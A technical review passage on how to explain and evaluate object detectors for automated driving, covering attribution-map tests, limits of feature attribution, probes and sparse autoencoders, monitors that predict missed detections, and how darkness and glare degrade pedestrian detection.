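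Deletion and insertion correctly favour map B in this example. In practice they share the main weakness of masking, since a detector may respond to the strangeness of a half-erased image. Removing pixels can also make a detector's box move or disappear, or create a new one elsewhere. *DExT* handles this in two ways. One follows a single candidate box throughout the test, and the other looks in the final output for a box with the same label and an IoU above 0.9, recording a class score of zero if there is none. In both settings, *DExT* measures seven effects of deletion and insertion, including changes in the class score, the IoU and the box's position, which gives 28 scores for each explanation method. No method was clearly best at explaining both labels and boxes for every detector.

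These tests are less informative about missed objects. If a pedestrian scores 0.28, deletion can lower the score by at most 0.28, so good and poor maps will have similar areas under the deletion curve. The shape of the insertion curve may be more useful than the area under it, which would not show a late drop in the score. If the pedestrian's score climbs to 0.45 and then drops to 0.28 as the last patches appear, something in those patches is probably suppressing the detection.

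### Comparing the methods

*DExT* ranks the same four methods that Padmanabhan and colleagues tested, on the same three detectors. Integrated gradients without SmoothGrad came last for all three. The best method overall was integrated gradients with SmoothGrad for EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad for SSD512, and plain guided backpropagation for Faster R-CNN.

The result for Faster R-CNN conflicts with that of the randomization test, where guided backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients scored 5. This may be because guided backpropagation emphasizes edges. Deleting an object's edges would lower the score of almost any detector, so a map could do well on deletion while reflecting little of what this detector had learned. The results also differ across detectors, as *DExT* reports the most faithful maps for SSD512, while EfficientDet-D0 did best in the randomization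 test. A single score is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method.

*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared D-RISE with two newer methods. D-CLOSE hides segments of several sizes and combines the results. G-CAME makes a gradient map and multiplies it by a bell-shaped mask around the object. The table shows the results of all three methods for Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, with 2,000 masks for D-CLOSE and D-RISE.

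| | D-CLOSE | G-CAME | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.912 | 0.718 | 0.867 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.049 | 0.169 | 0.152 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.863 | 0.549 | 0.715 |
| Pointing game | 88.49% | 96.13% | 84.12% |
| Highlighting inside the box | 36.13% | 70.11% | 20.74% |
| Seconds per explanation | 71.42 | 0.54 | 99.11 |

G-CAME did best in the pointing game and worst on insertion minus deletion. The same happened in the other three combinations of detector and photographs, which used YOLOX, a second set of photographs, or both. G-CAME's mask probably explains much of this, because the mask keeps the highlighting near the object even if the detector uses something farther away.

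The deletion and insertion tests may in turn favour D-CLOSE and D-RISE, which make their maps by hiding parts of the image, much as the tests do. In Zhao and Chan's comparison, the gradient method ODAM beat D-RISE clearly on insertion and narrowly on deletion. G-CAME's results are therefore weak evidence against gradient methods in general.

Neither *DExT* nor *ODExAI* used driving data for these rankings. Nogueira, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bounding Boxes in Deep Object Detectors Using Post Hoc Methods*, used the driving dataset KITTI, whose images contain more objects, and smaller ones, than ordinary photographs. They applied Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and D-RISE to several versions of Faster R-CNN and to a YOLO detector. They suggest that the many distant cars may explain the YOLO detector's low mAP of 0.647.

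Nogueira and colleagues wanted to explain a detector's bounding boxes rather than its labels. Gradient methods need a single number to start from, so they used the length of the box's diagonal and, separately, the diagonal's slope. Together these determine a box's width and height but not its position. If a pedestrian's box is 15 pixels too far to the right, its diagonal has the same length and slope as the correct one, so neither number captures the error. The maps were often vague. The researchers also tried comparing each box with a shifted or resized copy.

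In one comparison, the researchers concluded that D-RISE and guided backpropagation gave the most localized explanations, and that D-RISE highlighted more meaningful regions. They calculated some numerical scores but describe their evaluation as primarily visual. Their finding that D-RISE is easier for people to understand is mainly about plausibility. A localized map from guided backpropagation is also weak evidence of faithfulness, given how that method performed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights.

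### A mathematical limit

In some cases, the map doesn't contain the answer, so testing it further can't help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. As described for integrated gradients, completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score (or the average score, if there are several baselines).

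Linearity means that if the score is a sum of functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the SHAP family of Shapley methods, which includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a slightly lighter coat would have raised a pedestrian's score. The table shows two invented detectors that depend only on the coat's brightness.

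| Coat brightness | 0 (baseline) | 0.15 | 0.20 (actual) | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1: score | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Detector 2: score | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18 for both detectors. But at a confidence threshold of 0.3, detector 1 would find her if her coat were slightly lighter, and detector 2 would find her if it were slightly darker. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each feature in a sum can be treated like the coat.

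The reverse problem also occurs. A third detector could have the same scores as detector 1 between 0.15 and 0.25 but a score of 0.28 at the baseline. The coat's attribution would then be zero, even though a small change in its brightness would determine whether the detector found her.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range that the investigator is asking about. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the actual value with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. For any rule that uses only the attributions to tell two behaviours apart, such as "rises with brightness" and "falls with brightness", the theorem states:

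sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the chances that the rule correctly identifies each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all possible models. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, so its sum is 1. A perfect rule would have a sum of 2.

A worst-case result doesn't prove that integrated gradients fail on a particular trained detector, since training may produce only well-behaved networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. They prove that, for a simple family of curves, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to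 random guessing in almost every case.

Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The image tests used no object detectors and treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel rarely matters much. The attribution for a whole coat might be more reliable, although the theorem also covers groups of features.

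There are ways around the limit. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. Plain gradients correctly reveal sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, because they don't depend on a baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly. Suppose the score can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, and the investigator tries n random values within a range of width δ. The chance of noticing an effect of size ε is then, in the worst case:

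1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten features together, a chance of over 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An investigator who suspects the coat can therefore test that idea with a few runs, while an open-ended search for anything that might have mattered takes far more.

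The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, ODAM or D-RISE, because their values need not add up to a difference between two scores, but this doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues note that several masking methods work better than SHAP in practice, but that nobody has established mathematically when those methods are reliable.

### Maps and human attention

Liu and colleagues recorded where people looked while searching for vehicles in driving scenes from BDD100K. They used two sets of 160 images, with 49 participants for one and 27 for the other. Participants pressed a key once they thought they had found every car, truck and bus, then clicked where they remembered seeing them. The researchers blurred the eye fixations into maps and compared them with the maps that Grad-CAM and related methods produced for the detector YOLOv5s.

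The human maps did better on insertion than the detector's own attribution maps, even though the participants knew nothing about how the detector worked. On deletion, the human maps had the best final result, but FullGrad-CAM, which keeps the gradient at each position as ODAM does, was better in the early steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and the detector may use similar information.

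Another explanation is that the shape of the human maps suits the test. Each map consists of smooth patches covering all the vehicles in the image. Adding a whole patch to a black image gives the detector something recognizable, while adding scattered pixels may not. Liu and colleagues' own results support this. When they added only a learned blur to a basic gradient map, its insertion score rose from 0.0099 to 0.0805. They learned the blur's width from the human maps, and the blur added no information about what the detector had used in any particular image.

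HAG-XAI adjusts the blur and the treatment of positive and negative values to make a detector's maps resemble human attention. It has only eight adjustable parameters. On the driving images, its maps had a correlation of 0.69 with human attention and an insertion score of 0.0843. With the same settings, its insertion score on everyday photographs was 0.133, compared with 0.109 for Grad-CAM.

This training could produce misleading explanations of errors. People look at the vehicle, so the training rewards highlighting the vehicle even when the detector relies on something else. HAG-XAI has too few adjustable numbers to add highlighting wherever a person would look, but it can blur away small differences that might explain a mistake. The participants also searched only for vehicles, so the study doesn't show how well human attention matches the evidence a detector uses to detect pedestrians.

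*DExT* asked 52 people to compare pairs of maps for the same detection, labelled only as explanations from "Robot A" and "Robot B". It then ranked the explanation methods using ratings like those in chess. People preferred guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad for the two one-stage detectors and integrated gradients with SmoothGrad for Faster R-CNN. *DExT* acknowledges that these judgements are subjective and may not match what the detector used.

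Petsiuk and colleagues argue that the true benefits of explanations come only when developers can use them to improve a model significantly. A useful map for safety drivers and investigators would help them predict when the detector will fail. Neither Liu and colleagues nor *DExT* asked participants to make such predictions.

Such a test could show one group a detector's boxes and scores for a set of street images, and show another group the attribution maps as well. Both groups would then predict whether the detector would find the pedestrians in new images. With the invented crosswalk detector, people who had seen map B should expect misses away from the stripes. People who had seen map A might do worse than those who had seen no map.

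## What can be read from internal activations

An attribution map may highlight a pedestrian's legs without showing whether the detector recognized them as legs. To learn what the detector represents at that spot, researchers examine its activations, the numbers each layer calculates from the image. This requires access to its internals.

### Training a probe

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a detector's features still register the legs of pedestrians it misses. She first freezes the network so that its weights can't change. She runs it on labelled images and saves the activations at one layer, for example a list of 256 numbers for each candidate box, and notes whether legs are visible in that box. Then she trains a small model, the probe, to predict the note from the numbers. It is usually a linear classifier:

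p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A small probe is better than a large one because a large probe could learn to recognize legs by itself from any features that preserve the picture.

The engineer tests the probe on scenes that were not in its training data. Consecutive frames of a drive are nearly identical, so if she split them at random between training and testing, the probe could do well by recognizing the street. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) held out entire driving logs for this reason when they tested probes on a driving model in *Driving the Wrong Way*. They also lowered a representation's score if a classifier could use it to identify which recording a frame came from.

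The last step is a control task. The engineer randomly assigns "yes" or "no" to each category of object, such as "yes" for every bus and "no" for every bicycle, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. If the probe is 92% accurate for legs and 89% accurate for the random labels, it is flexible enough to learn almost any rule, and the result for legs means little. A control result of 60% would make the 92% more convincing. She can also run the probe on a network with scrambled weights to check how much of the accuracy depends on training, because even random filters preserve some of the picture.

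A probe that passes these checks shows that the information is present, but the detector may not use it. Suppose one channel has an activation of 5 wherever legs are visible and 0 elsewhere, but the detector's classifier gives that channel a weight of zero. The probe will detect the legs every time, yet the channel has no effect on the pedestrian's score. To test whether the detector uses a channel, the engineer has to change the channel's activation and see whether the score changes. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present, because the network may encode it nonlinearly.

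### Speeds that a model represents but doesn't report

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so researchers can compare a probe's output with the model's answer. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) showed such models five dashcam frames, half a second apart, and asked how fast the car was going. They also trained linear probes on the models' activations, using 6,000 samples from 547 scenes, and tested the probes on 150 other scenes.

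For the three models whose probes estimated speed in km/h, the probes were off by 4.7 to 5.8 km/h on average, and the models' own answers by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. Always guessing the median speed would have given an error of 10.5 km/h. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on examples with known speeds. When Winter and colleagues trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL, on the same task, its answers became about as accurate as its probe. Its score for sorting speeds into three classes rose from 40.9% to 90.1%.

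The probes probably relied partly on the type of road rather than movement. Given a single frame, they still scored between 56% and 62% on the three speed classes, where chance is 33%.

The probes did much worse at reading the speed of another vehicle that the researchers had marked with a green box, scoring between 29% and 50%. The models therefore probably represent that speed only weakly. This result is also a rough control, because a probe flexible enough to learn anything would have succeeded here too. Wrong answers about the car's own speed thus seem to have a different cause from wrong answers about another vehicle's speed. Similarly, if a probe can find a missed pedestrian in the detector's features, the fault is probably in the later steps.

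### Directions for legs and wheels

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. If the probe is trained to detect a concept that people can name, such as "leg" or "wheel", this direction is called a concept vector. Its dot product with the activations at a position measures how strongly the network represents the concept there.

*Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* (2015) looked for object parts without labels by grouping similar activations into clusters. For most parts, one of the clusters was a fairly good detector, but one part could correspond to several clusters and one cluster to several parts.

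Concept vectors can also be unstable. With 256 numbers per position and a few dozen example images, many different directions will separate legs from everything else. Two probes trained on different examples might both be right 95% of the time even though their directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.3. If the engineer then altered the activations along one of these directions to see whether the detection changed, the result could depend on which examples she chose.

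Concept vectors are hard to compare between layers, or between separately trained copies of one detector, because the activations don't share coordinates. For example, channel 12 may respond to legs in one copy and to kerbs in another. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for several layers of three detectors, YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD. One way around the problem is to compare the images in which each vector detects its concept.

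### Linking concepts to a single detection

Investigators usually want to know which concepts contributed to a particular box, which a concept vector doesn't show because it describes the network in general. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for this called L-CRP. It treats every channel as a concept and uses layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the box's class score among the channels. It then continues the backward pass with only one channel's share, which produces a map of the parts of the image that contributed through that channel. Researchers work out what the channel responds to by looking at the training images in which it was most relevant.

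A channel's relevance can differ greatly from its activation. One channel in YOLOv6 responded to the spotted skin of every giraffe in a picture, but for the box around one giraffe, only that giraffe's spots were relevant. To check the method, Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels one by one and measured how far the box's class score fell. In YOLOv5, switching off the most relevant channels first scored 2.39 (higher is better), compared with 1.43 for switching off the most active channels first. The figures for YOLOv6 were 1.45 and 1.00. Because these tests change the network, they give better evidence than a probe that the network uses a channel, although setting a channel to zero may create a combination of activations that never occurs with real images.

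A full explanation of one detection would take a long time to read. Accounting for 80% of the relevance took 18% to 23% of YOLOv6's channels and 35% to 53% of YOLOv5's, depending on the version of the method. In a layer with 512 channels, 18% is about 90.

L-CRP is more practical for finding detectors that rely on the background. Dreyer and colleagues calculate a context score for each concept:

C = positive relevance outside the object's box / all positive relevance

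In the invented detector that recognizes pedestrians by crosswalk stripes, the stripe concept would have a context score close to 1 and the leg concept a score close to 0. To test these scores, the researchers replaced or blended the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each concept's relevance changed. The correlation between this change and the context score was 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6.

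The scores showed that YOLOv6 used dogs to detect frisbees. Switching off the dog channels lowered the raw frisbee score by about 6% in pictures with a dog and made no significant difference in pictures without one. In one picture, removing the dog itself made YOLOv6 miss the frisbee. The dog channels may carry only part of the evidence from the dog, or this frisbee may have been a borderline case. The pattern was similar for surfboards, which appeared with a person in 97% of cases in the training data. Switching off just three background channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard in some pictures.

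A detector in a car could depend on crosswalks or parked cars in the same way. But Dreyer and colleagues tested their two detectors only on everyday photographs. They used street scenes for a different kind of network, which labels every pixel.

For a missed pedestrian, L-CRP can start from a candidate box that the detector discarded. Like ODAM, though, it leaves out any channel with zero activation, such as a torso channel that doesn't respond to her dark coat. Comparing her with other pedestrians could reveal the missing channel. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) describes a method that summarizes a model's typical use of concepts as a set of prototypes. If the torso channel usually contributes a fifth of a pedestrian's score but contributes nothing to hers, its inactivity is a good candidate for the cause. The engineer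 could then raise the channel to its usual level and see whether the detection returned.

### Sparse autoencoders

L-CRP assumes that each channel stands for one thing, but a channel may respond to both wheels and faces. Networks often learn more features than they have channels, so several features have to share. Dictionary learning tries to separate them by describing each list of activations x as a combination of a few directions:

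x ≈ Dz

D is the dictionary, with one direction in each column, and z contains the amount of each direction present in x. D normally has more directions than x has entries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns D along with an encoder E, which calculates z from x. Training minimizes the error ‖x − D E(x)‖² and forces most entries of z to be zero, for example by keeping only the k largest.

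Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary has three directions: legs at (1, 0), wheels at (0, 1) and headlights at (0.7, 0.7). An activation of (0.7, 0.7) could come from a headlight, or from legs and wheels together. The autoencoder encodes it as a headlight because that uses only one direction. This is reasonable in most traffic but wrong for a person pushing a bicycle.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, the method also can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data. If pedestrians and crosswalks always appeared together, the dictionary might have one direction for both. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies the method to vision transformers, accordingly treats the directions as hypotheses to test by intervention.

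Motzkus and Bernhard used sparse autoencoders on two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPAD. These models take camera images and the car's own speed and acceleration, and score possible paths for the car instead of passing boxes to separate planning software. They inserted the autoencoder just before the scoring step. Some of its directions responded to a car ahead, others to intersections, and one to the yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene, the left-turn direction was strongly active, which showed that GTRS had detected the markings. The direction's relevance showed that it counted against the path GTRS chose, which went straight on.

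To measure each direction's influence, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced its value with the average over the dataset and recorded how the model's outputs changed. The "car ahead" directions affected the predicted score for obeying traffic lights, apparently because the model had learned that cars often stop in front of the vehicle at red lights.

The researchers then switched off three directions in GTRS. One had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table shows the results on the driving benchmark NAVSIM, where higher scores are better.

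| | Autoencoder, nothing switched off | Three directions switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

GTRS became more cautious, making less progress but fewer serious errors. Its overall score also exceeded the 0.524 it achieved without an autoencoder. However, the score is sensitive to small changes in the activations. Even among the autoencoders that reproduced at least 98% of the variance, the score with nothing switched off ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report what happens when three other directions are switched off, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain is specific to these three. They also don't identify what the three directions represent, so the intervention doesn't explain in human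 terms what had been wrong with the model's driving.

Sparse autoencoders seem to be rare in research on object detectors themselves. To study missed pedestrians, researchers could train one on the features of candidate boxes and look for directions that are weaker in the missed pedestrians than in the detected ones. They could then strengthen those directions and check whether the detector finds the pedestrians it had missed.

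### Detectors built around body parts

Instead of searching for concepts in a finished network, engineers can build them in. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, designed a detector that learns one concept vector each for heads, torsos, arms and legs. At every position, it calculates the squared distance between the features z and a concept vector c:

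Δ = Σₖ (zₖ − cₖ)²

A position counts as a given body part if the distance between its features and the vector for that part is below a threshold. Training pulls the features of legs towards the leg vector and pushes those of other body parts and the background away from it. This training requires images with labelled body parts, and Feifel used synthetic street scenes.

Feifel also trained a network without concept vectors, and it marked body parts about as accurately as the network with them. But when Feifel averaged this network's leg features, the distances from that average to leg features and to background features overlapped heavily. A network can evidently recognize legs without storing them as a compact group, so a concept vector made by averaging would describe such a network poorly.

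Using the concept vectors reduces accuracy only slightly. The table gives the miss rates for clearly visible pedestrians in the synthetic scenes, averaged over several levels of false alarms. MDLA and HRNet are two alternative designs for the part of the network that extracts features.

| | Without concept vectors | With concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MDLA, nearer pedestrians | 3.76% | 3.45% |
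| MDLA, farther pedestrians | 3.29% | 3.18% |
| HRNet, nearer pedestrians | 4.69% | 4.68% |
| HRNet, farther pedestrians | 3.22% | 3.24% |

At one false alarm per image, the detector with concept vectors missed slightly more pedestrians: 1.92% against 1.73% of nearer ones, and 1.38% against 0.90% of farther ones.

The larger drop in detection performance came from making the network mark body parts at all. On real street scenes, this raised the averaged miss rate for nearer pedestrians with all four feature extractors that Feifel tried, for example from 2.18% to 3.03% with MDLA and from 1.00% to 2.65% with HRNet. Feifel attributes the increase to boxes of the wrong size or in the wrong place. The increase can't be seen by comparing two networks that both mark body parts.

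The concept vectors did help when Feifel trained the networks on synthetic scenes and tested them on real ones. The miss rate for nearer pedestrians was 17.44% with concept vectors and 19.79% without. Both rates are far above the 3.03% for a network trained on real images.

The network predicts body parts and boxes in two parallel branches that share the same features, so a box need not depend on the body parts inside it, and those parts may not explain it. The body parts can still help locate the fault when the network misses a pedestrian. If it marks her legs and torso but outputs no box, the shared features were probably good enough, and the fault is probably in the box branch or a later step. A car could also treat legs without a box as a warning.

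An earlier version of Feifel's detector connects the two more directly. It finds the centres of pedestrians by their distance from four prototypes, which are concept vectors that the network learns without labelled body parts. With MDLA on real street scenes, this lowered the miss rate for nearer pedestrians from 2.18% to 0.92% but raised it for farther ones from 5.07% to 6.89%. However, Feifel found it hard to tell what distinguished one prototype from another. Detections in this version depend on concepts that nobody can name, while the boxes in the later version may not depend on its named body parts.

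Feifel also ran a statistical test showing that correctly recognized body parts are closer to their concept vectors than the background is. This is weak evidence, because the network recognizes a body part by its closeness to the vector. The test also leaves out the body parts the network failed to recognize, which matter most for explaining missed detections.

### Monitors that predict misses

A probe can also learn to predict whether the detector has just made a mistake. *Did You Miss the Sign?* presented an early monitor of this kind, which raises an alarm when the detector misses a traffic sign. Other monitors compare the outputs of several sensors or algorithms and raise an alarm when they disagree. Monitors can also compare detections across frames, since an object that disappears for one frame and then returns was probably there throughout. These comparisons don't require access to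 activations, but they fail if every sensor misses an object or if the detector misses it in every frame.

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents Layer Feature Attention, a monitor that reads four layers of the detector's backbone. It averages each channel over the whole image, and a small transformer combines the four resulting lists of averages to predict whether the detector missed an object in the frame. A frame counts as a miss if at least one labelled vehicle or person has no matching box of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. Keser and Knoll trained and tested the monitor on separate images from two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD100K.

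They compared it with several older monitors, including one that uses only the last layer. The table gives each monitor's AUROC and the share of error frames for which it raised no alarm. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a random error frame as riskier than a random error-free frame, so guessing would score 0.5.

| | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, LFA | No alarm, last layer | No alarm, LFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
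| DETR, KITTI | 0.89 | 0.91 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.79 | 0.84 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.77 | 0.80 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70 | 0.72 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in all four cases, but with DETR on KITTI it overlooked more than three times as many error frames as the older monitor. Keser and Knoll suggest this happened because DETR made few errors on KITTI, which left the numbers of frames with and without errors unbalanced. But if their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, refer to error frames, more than half of the test frames must have contained a miss.

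The low figure of 3.1% for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K also came with false alarms, which made up about three in ten of all alarms on the same reading of the F1 scores. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms on KITTI in which the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the dataset's labels left out. They attribute the alarms to the incomplete labels, but adding the missing labels would not make these alarms correct, because the detector had not missed the objects.

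Keser and Knoll also use the monitor's attention weights to explain where errors show up in the detector. With Faster R-CNN, the second layer had the largest weight on KITTI (0.50) and the third on BDD100K (0.67). They suggest that deeper features give a more reliable signal in BDD100K's varied weather and lighting. The weights seem to help the monitor, since replacing them with a plain average on KITTI raised the share of error frames it overlooked from 19.9% to 27.8%. But they only show how the monitor uses the detector's layers, so they can't establish which layer caused a miss.

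A monitor can predict misses well without detecting anything that causes them. Suppose a detector misses each object with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. A frame with two objects then has a 10% chance of containing a miss, and a frame with 20 objects has a 64% chance. A monitor that only estimated how crowded the street was would do much better than guessing. LFA could easily learn to do this, because averaging over the whole image preserves a rough measure of how much traffic there is. The averaging also discards the position of every object, so LFA can't identify which one the detector missed. Darkness could serve as a similar shortcut if misses are more common at night.

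An alarm based on crowding may still be useful, because the car could slow down in response. To explain a miss, however, the monitor would have to respond to something that differs between a missed pedestrian and a detected one in the same conditions. Label flicker allows this comparison. When the detector finds the pedestrian at the kerb in one frame and misses her in the next, the street, the light and the number of objects are almost unchanged. If the monitor's output is unchanged too, it is probably responding to the scene. If its output rises with the miss, engineers could trace which activations produced the rise, restore them to their values in the previous frame and check whether the detector finds her again.

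## Experiments in darkness, glare and flashing light

A camera sensor counts photons, and the count varies by chance. If a pixel should receive N photons, its count will typically be off by about √N. Loh and Chan (2018), in *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset*, note that this variation, known as Poisson noise, dominates low-light photographs because so few photons reach the sensor.

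Suppose in daylight a pixel on the road receives 10,000 photons and a pixel on a pedestrian's dark coat receives 8,000. The difference is 2,000 and the combined noise is √18,000, or about 134, so the difference is about 15 times the noise. With a hundredth of the light, the counts are 100 and 80. The difference is 20 and the noise is about 13, so the difference is only about 1.5 times the noise. A network can average over many pixels to reduce the noise, but a distant pedestrian covers few of them.

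Cameras can compensate for darkness with a higher sensitivity setting (ISO), which brightens the image but amplifies the noise along with the signal, or with a longer exposure, which collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) lowered their camera's frame rate from 10 frames per second by day to 6 at night to allow longer exposures. With their camera, a pedestrian crossing 20 metres away at 1.4 metres per second would move about 8 pixels during a 1/30-second exposure, but only half a pixel during a 1/500-second exposure.

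Headlights and low sun can push pixels to their maximum value, so the brightest areas turn a uniform white and lose all detail. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture as flare. If flare adds 400 photons to every pixel in the night example, each road pixel receives 500 and each coat pixel 480. The difference is still 20, but the noise rises to 31, so the ratio of difference to noise falls to 0.64 and the pedestrian becomes harder to detect.

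### From pixels to scores

These effects on the image are well understood, but the account of how they change a detector's activations is partly inference. A filter in the first convolutional layer multiplies brightness values by weights and adds the results, so a fainter edge between coat and road produces a smaller activation. Later layers combine the outputs of many such filters nonlinearly, so their activations may not shrink in proportion.

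If they did, the scores would fall and move closer together. Suppose a classifier's raw outputs for a candidate box are 4 for pedestrian, 2 for bicycle and 1 for background. The table shows the softmax scores as all three outputs shrink.

| | Full strength | Half | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Bicycle | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Background | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

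The gap between pedestrian and bicycle narrows from 0.73 to 0.19, so a smaller disturbance is enough to change the label.

Loh and Chan trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, on equal numbers of bright and dark photographs and plotted its high-level features. The bright and dark images formed separate groups, even among images of the same kind of object. They conclude that darkness alters the features. However, the bright images came from an existing dataset and most of the dark ones from web searches, so the separation may partly reflect differences in photographic style. The plot also doesn't show whether the features of dark images are weaker.

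Their other experiment suggests that noise is only part of the problem. Loh and Chan cleaned the dark images with a denoising program, then ran four older methods on them that propose boxes from edges and similar hand-designed features. One method improved from finding 53.0% of the objects to 54.9%, another stayed the same, and two got worse. Denoising can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded, and in these images it also added artifacts.

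### Comparing day with night

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in bad weather and at night. The table shows how far mAP@50 fell from its value on clear daytime test images.

| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
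| YOLOv8n | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

The night figures overstate the loss for most road users because they give four classes equal weight, although the night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's average precision fell by 91% for trucks and 78% for buses, but by 35% for people and 22% for cars. The combined drop for cars and people is about 27%.

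YOLO11m did worse on pedestrians at night mainly because it missed more of them. Recall fell from 55% by day to 36% at night, while precision hardly changed (75% by day and 74% at night). The confidence scores of all three YOLO detectors matched their accuracy slightly better at night than by day, but this calculation includes only the boxes that a detector outputs, so missed pedestrians don't affect it.

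Mahin and colleagues attribute the drops solely to the change in conditions, but the camera and roads also changed between the two datasets. The change of dataset probably isn't the main reason for the poor night results, because the detectors' performance barely dropped on the fog images, which also come from ACDC. The foggy streets could still have been easier in other ways, such as being less crowded.

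Using a single dataset doesn't remove the problem. According to *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026), BDD100K has enough people on city streets for a test both by day and at night, but enough on residential streets only by day. A simple comparison of day and night would therefore also compare different kinds of street. *WorkIng* (2026), a dataset of highway work zones, has a similar imbalance. The lidar detector CenterPoint scored 79.40 by day and 81.55 at night, but the night test left out buses, motorcycles and pedestrians because there were too few of them. *WorkIng* warns against comparing the two scores directly.

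How well a detector finds pedestrians at night depends on its training as well as the light. In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) used a generative model to turn daytime street scenes into night scenes and reused the original pedestrian boxes as labels. Training on these images lowered the night-time miss rate of the detector Pedestron from 20% to 16%, and of a YOLO detector from 19% to 18%. Training on the full set of real night images gave miss rates of 14% and 16%. The test images were no brighter, so some of the missed pedestrians must have been recognizable from the pixels.

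### The same scene in different light

Running a detector on an image and a corrupted copy keeps the scene constant, so any drop in the score must come from the corruption. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built three test sets for this purpose in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* by applying many types of corruption to existing images. Detectors of the time fell to as little as 30% to 60% of their original performance. Repainting the training images in different artistic styles made the detectors considerably more robust. But adding noise to a daytime photograph doesn't turn on the headlights or move the shadows, so the results for noise don't measure how well a detector works at night.

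Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes by day and at night. On a closed 69-acre test field, a car drove itself along recorded routes at about 9 mph, past vehicles parked in fixed positions. A program matched daytime and night-time images taken within 5 centimetres of each other, and four people then removed pairs in which something had moved, leaving 9,538. Earlier real-world pairs, matched by GPS, could be metres apart and contain different traffic. The researchers also varied the street lamps and the parked cars' headlights to create 12 lighting conditions.

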